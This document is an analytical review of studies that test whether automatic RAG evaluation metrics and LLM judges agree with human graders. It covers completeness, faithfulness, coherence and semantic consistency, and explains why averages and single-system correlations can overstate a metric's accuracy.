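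Embeddings and word counts may detect omissions more easily than errors. A response that leaves out half the reference loses a lot of shared content, while a wrong deadline changes a single word. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fit this pattern, with higher correlations for completeness than for correctness. BLEU has a higher correlation for correctness, probably because it counts how much of the response's wording appears in the reference and so penalises additions more than omissions.

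The test also overrates metrics that miss small errors. Two real systems seldom give answers that differ only in a number, so a metric that can't tell 30 days from 90 may rarely score lower because of it.

### How high could a metric score?

The correlation between the two annotators is a useful comparison for the metrics. Ru and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, but a metric could exceed it. The annotators differ because both make some mistakes, whereas a perfect metric would differ from an annotator only where that annotator was mistaken.

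If the annotators are equally reliable and their mistakes are independent, a perfect metric's correlation with either one is the square root of their correlation with each other:

- Correctness: √0.6367 = 0.80
- Completeness: √0.7191 = 0.85

By this standard RAGCHECKER, at 0.50 and 0.61, had further to go than the table suggests.

The annotators' mistakes may not have been independent, however. To make the job easier, the annotation tool showed them GPT-4 critiques comparing each response with the reference. Two people who read the same critique will tend to overlook the same errors. A metric that runs on a language model may well overlook them too, which would raise its correlation with the annotators without making its grades more accurate. Measuring the critiques' effect would require repeating the test without them.

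The annotators' ratings on a five-point scale were within one step of each other 90.95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random would be within one step 52% of the time.

### RAGEval compares averages

In the abstract of the ACL version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues report that RAGEval's scores have "a high level of consistency with human evaluations". Their evidence is mostly a comparison of averages.

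The 2024 version of the test used 420 examples, all from one model. In the 2025 revision, Zhu and colleagues report a test on 210 questions, with three people labelling each one. The table shows how far the judge's average was from the human average, in percentage points.

| Score | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.85 | 1.72 |
| Hallucination | 1.42 | 2.97 |
| Irrelevance | 2.43 | 1.25 |

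The averages are close. The paper reports an overall difference of 1.67%, but the six figures average 2.27 points, and it is unclear how the researchers calculated the lower number.

Close averages don't show that the judge labelled individual key points correctly. If it wrongly accepted 10% of all key points and wrongly rejected another 10%, its average would exactly match the human average, even though it was wrong about one key point in five.

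The three human graders agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77), which is evidence that RAGEval's labels are clear enough for people to apply consistently. Calculating kappa between the judge and the human graders would be far more informative than the averages, and it would need no new data.

Differences of this size also matter when systems have similar scores. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are only one point apart on English completeness (69.36% and 68.37%), while the judge and the human graders differ by 3.85 points. The ranking would still hold if the judge scored every system too high or too low by the same amount. A test on one model's responses can't show whether it does, because the judge might score another model's style differently.

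### A test on one company's documents

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from four software libraries on a system that the French telecoms company Orange was developing. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about internal documents, 15 of which had no answer in the documents. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.

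Two evaluators then gave every response a single grade from 1 to 5:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but missing useful information or padded with unimportant information
- 3: partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference has the answer
- 2: factually incorrect
- 1: off topic

Their grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, and Brabant used the average of the two as the human grade.

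RAGCHECKER's scores, especially recall, correlated very strongly with the human grades. METEOR, a word-matching metric that many researchers consider obsolete, also did surprisingly well. It weights recall more than precision, so the two results may have the same cause. If most of the system's bad answers lacked the right facts, any score that measures whether those facts are present would separate good answers from bad ones.

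The hallucination and faithfulness metrics, which do not use the reference, correlated only weakly with the human grades. Opik, one of the four libraries, also scores harmful content, and as expected, this score did not correlate with the grades.

A single grade makes it hard to tell which criterion a metric captures. A grade of 4 can reflect either an omission, which lowers RAGCHECKER's recall, or an unnecessary addition, which lowers its precision. The scale also places "I don't know" above a wrong answer, while recall gives zero to both.

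With only 96 questions, the margins of error are wide. A correlation of 0.70, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.79. Because the results depend so much on the study's design, Brabant doesn't treat them as a ranking of the metrics.

### How question difficulty inflates a correlation

In that study, RAGCHECKER's claim recall had one of the highest correlations with the human grades for the responses, close to 0.7. This is hard to believe because claim recall measures how many of the reference's facts appear in the retrieved passages and doesn't use the response. A simpler measure of retrieval, the share of the words in the correct passages that the system retrieved, reached only 0.35.

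Good retrieval leads to better answers, but Brabant doubts that this explains the whole result. Claim recall probably also reflects how easy the question is. An easy question tends to have a short, plainly stated answer, which helps the claim checker find it in the passages and the generator write a good response.

This can be misleading. In an invented example, System A answers each of three questions better than System B, and a metric measures only how easy each question is.

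| Question | Human grade for A | Human grade for B | Metric's score for either system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The metric's correlation with the human grades is 0.99 within each system. But it gives both systems the same score on every question, so it is useless for choosing between them. Testing the metric on only one system would not reveal this flaw.

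A low correlation is more informative than a high one when a study covers only one system. Brabant argues that a metric that correlates poorly with the human grades can't be measuring what those grades measure, so such a study can still rule metrics out.

To remove the effect of question difficulty, researchers need at least two systems answering the same questions. They can then check whether the metric gives the higher score to the response people prefer, as Ru and colleagues do. With more systems, they can calculate the correlation between metric and human scores across systems for each question, then average the results. Brabant cites two studies that found this method better at distinguishing good metrics from bad ones than correlating the systems' overall averages.

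Even when responses to the same question are compared, differences in length can inflate a metric's agreement with human graders. In RAGCHECKER's main experiment, GPT-4's responses averaged 12 claims, compared with 9 or 10 for Llama 3 70B. Longer responses usually cover more of the reference, so a simple word count would probably have some correlation with human ratings of completeness. Testing word count alongside the published metrics would show how much of their agreement with graders comes from length.

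### Do faithfulness metrics measure faithfulness?

Ragas faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings of correctness in the RAGCHECKER test, and similar metrics did poorly in a study at Orange. But these metrics measure whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and people in both studies were grading something else. Agreement is much higher when people grade that support.

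Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had two experts grade 50 answers from 0 to 1 for the share of factual claims that the passages supported. They told the experts to ignore their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 graded the same answers using Ragas.

| | The two experts | Ragas and expert 1 | Ragas and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
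| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% | |

Average scores were close too, at 0.745 and 0.701 for the experts and 0.764 for Ragas. The Kendall correlations are lower than is usual with Pearson correlations of about 0.8, probably because a few clearly unsupported answers account for much of the Pearson figure and Ragas ranks the rest less accurately.

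So the same metric can agree with human graders fairly well or hardly at all, depending on what they grade. A faithfulness score that correlates poorly with correctness can't replace a comparison with the reference answer, but it may still measure faithfulness well.

Levy and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 220 examples with the same instructions. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's, lower than GPT-5.1's correlation with either expert. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the examples were different and correlations fall when most answers are similarly good. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on results from 50 answers.

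Answer length also affected the scores. A model answered 50 questions under three prompts, using the same passages each time. One-sentence answers averaged 0.823 for faithfulness, answers with no length instruction 0.862, and detailed answers 0.644. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored highest.

Levy and colleagues say the detailed answers have a low raw score because they contain more claims to check. But faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages support, so extra claims lower it only if they are less well supported than the others. The detailed answers probably went further beyond the passages, which a user would want to know, so the raw scores shouldn't be dismissed.

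### Finding the unsupported statements

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, built a version of Ragas for R and compared it with two human graders on three document collections. The graders agreed closely with each other. The software matched them closely in aggregate, but less closely on which statements lacked support and on whether the most useful passages came first.

The main reason to run a faithfulness check is to find unsupported statements. Suppose human graders find 5 unsupported statements among 100, and an automated judge flags 2 of those 5 along with 2 supported statements. The judge agrees with the graders on 95 statements, and its faithfulness score is 96%, compared with their 95%. But it misses 3 of the 5 errors, and half of its flags are false alarms.

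A test of a hallucination metric should report the share of real errors the metric detects and the share of its warnings that are correct, because correlations and averages mostly reflect the many statements that nobody disputes.

### Ranking systems is easier than grading answers

An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better can tolerate many wrong grades. If a judge's errors are independent and typically 0.3 per response, its average score over 100 questions is typically off by only 0.03.

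This helps explain why automatic scoring looks better in studies of whole systems. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) tested a fully automatic version of the nugget method used in the TREC track for RAG. In this version, language models write the list of essential facts and check responses against it. Its ranking of systems correlated strongly with rankings from evaluations done partly or entirely by human assessors, which is encouraging for grading completeness.

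Agreement with human graders on average scores is weaker evidence that a judge grades any single response correctly. A company that uses a judge to block incomplete answers before customers see them needs the individual grades to be right, and averaging doesn't correct errors in those.

Rankings also become unreliable when the systems are nearly equal. Levy and colleagues ranked 122 versions of a RAG system by faithfulness but acknowledge that 50 human-graded answers, fewer than one per version, can't validate the ranking. They therefore rely on differences between broad groups of versions.

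They also had two language models compare pairs of answers from 12 of the versions. They mostly chose pairs with similar Ragas scores. The models judged 79% of the comparisons to be ties. The ranking from the remaining comparisons had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. With 12 versions, that is compatible with no relationship, so it doesn't show that Ragas ranked them backwards. These results suggest that small differences in faithfulness scores mean very little.

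### What do readers think of coherence and coverage?

The studies so far mostly concern facts, but Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) also asked people about coherence in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. For each of 65 topics, they had three responses written by people and three by GPT-4o, with each set consisting of a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Five paid workers compared each pair of responses on seven questions, including which was easier to follow (logical coherence), which covered more aspects of the topic (broad coverage) and which gave more detailed explanations (deep coverage).

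The human graders agreed with one another only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha for logical coherence rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after the researchers removed roughly the least reliable quarter of the graders, and alpha for broad coverage rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the method scores a grader's reliability largely by agreement with the others.

In about a fifth of the pairs, the responses were so similar that the workers reached no majority on most questions. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, they couldn't agree either. No judge can match human opinion on pairs like these, because people don't agree about them. Workers agreed no better when they scored responses one at a time, with an alpha of 0.21 even after unreliable workers had been removed.

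Human graders distinguished coherence from coverage. Their verdicts on logical coherence and broad coverage had a Kendall correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.57 for their verdicts on the two kinds of coverage.

GPT-4o did not agree with the human graders. The table shows alpha for two of the questions on coverage and one on coherence. GPT-4o judged each question in a separate prompt.

| Question | GPT-4o with the responses in either order | GPT-4o and people |
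|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Broad coverage | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Deep coverage | 0.37 | 0.00 |

On coherence, GPT-4o was consistent with itself, but its agreement with people was close to chance. Its verdicts on the seven questions were highly correlated, so Gienapp and colleagues suggest that it formed a general preference and applied it to every question. When GPT-4o judged all seven in one prompt, it distinguished between them slightly better, but its agreement with people didn't improve.

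The judge was a model from August 2024 working without a reference answer, and today's judges may do much better. But the test also shows that a better model alone won't settle what coherence means. Readers found GPT-4o's bulleted lists far easier to follow than its essays, rating them 5.4 and 3.1 on average for logical coherence on a scale from 1 to 6. A judge told to reward "coherent paragraphs", as in the scale used by Zhao and colleagues, could easily prefer the essays.

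Word matching also did badly. For each topic, the researchers used BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore to rank five responses by their similarity to the one people had ranked highest. The best Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.34, for BLEU on logical coherence. BLEU can't detect whether a text is easy to follow, so its score probably reflected something correlated with coherence in these responses, such as the bulleted format or GPT-4o's typical wording.

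### Why are human labels for completeness scarce?

Omissions take more work to label than errors. An annotator can catch a wrong deadline by checking the sentence that contains it, but to notice a missing one, they have to know that the answer should have included a deadline. That means reading the reference or the source documents and keeping a list of what matters. Two annotators may also disagree about whether a missing fact was essential.

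Cost alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle to collecting human judgments. Gienapp and colleagues paid about $0.30 for five people to compare a pair of responses on one question. At that price, judging 280 pairs on four criteria would cost about $340. But their workers didn't have a reference to study, and experts in medicine or law charge far more than crowd workers.

*LLM Jury-on-Demand*, a method for combining several judges, works around the shortage of labelled examples by deleting sentences from complete responses. Removing a sentence with an essential fact always makes a complete response less complete, so nobody has to label the shorter version. A researcher can make thousands of such examples and check whether a judge lowers its score each time.

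The correct paraphrase from an earlier example shows how testing a judge by deleting sentences can mislead: "You have 30 days to send back anything you haven't used. It costs nothing, and the money goes back on the card you paid with." Deleting either sentence reduces completeness from 4/4 to 2/4. But deleting the first also leaves the "it" in "It costs nothing" unexplained, so a judge could lower its score for the awkward opening without noticing the missing deadline. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would also pass both tests, because either deletion shortens the answer.

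Real omissions often leave out part of a sentence rather than a whole one. For example, a system may write "you can return items within 30 days" and drop the condition that the items must be unused. Deleting single words or phrases would test this better, though it also risks turning an omission into an error. Checking that success on artificial omissions carries over to real ones would still require a small set of human labels for real omissions.

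### Semantic consistency has mostly indirect evidence

A direct test would ask people whether a full-length response means the same as its reference, then compare their answers with the judge's. The studies above come close to this but don't do it. Ragas answer similarity is meant to capture shared meaning, and in the test by Ru and colleagues its Pearson correlation with annotators' overall preferences was 0.48. RAGCHECKER's F1 score comes closest to checking entailment in both directions, and RAGCHECKER's correlation with the same ratings was 0.62. But overall preference covers more than closeness in meaning, since a person may prefer a response because it adds something useful that the reference lacks.

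The evidence is better for grading short answers. For example, BEM agreed with human raters 89.7% of the time in the study by Bulian and colleagues. It may not be as accurate on full-length responses, and the human comparison for ConsJudge covered only which response was best overall.

The newest judge these studies compare with human graders is GPT-5.1, which they test only on faithfulness. Most of the other figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what current judges can do. The table lists the evidence for each criterion, with faithfulness listed separately because some frameworks call unsupported content "hallucination".

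| Criterion | Evidence from people | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (contradicting the reference) | Averages within 1.4 to 3.0 points (Zhu and colleagues); correlation of 0.50 for correctness (Ru and colleagues) | Averages hide individual errors; RAGCHECKER's precision also penalises harmless additions |
| Faithfulness (support from the passages) | Correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 (Levy and colleagues); close match in aggregate (Rehman and colleagues) | Only 50 answers in the first study; weaker agreement on unsupported statements in the second |
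| Completeness | Correlation of 0.61 (Ru and colleagues); averages within 1.7 to 3.9 points (Zhu and colleagues); similar rankings of systems (*The Great Nugget Recall*) | Annotators saw GPT-4's critiques in the first study; the other two say little about single answers |
| Coherence | Alpha of 0.39 among people and 0.16 between people and GPT-4o (Gienapp and colleagues) | Judge from 2024; people preferred bulleted lists |
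| Semantic consistency | Correlation of 0.48 between answer similarity and overall preference (Ru and colleagues); 89.7% agreement on short answers (Bulian and colleagues) | Neither tests whether full-length answers have the same meaning |
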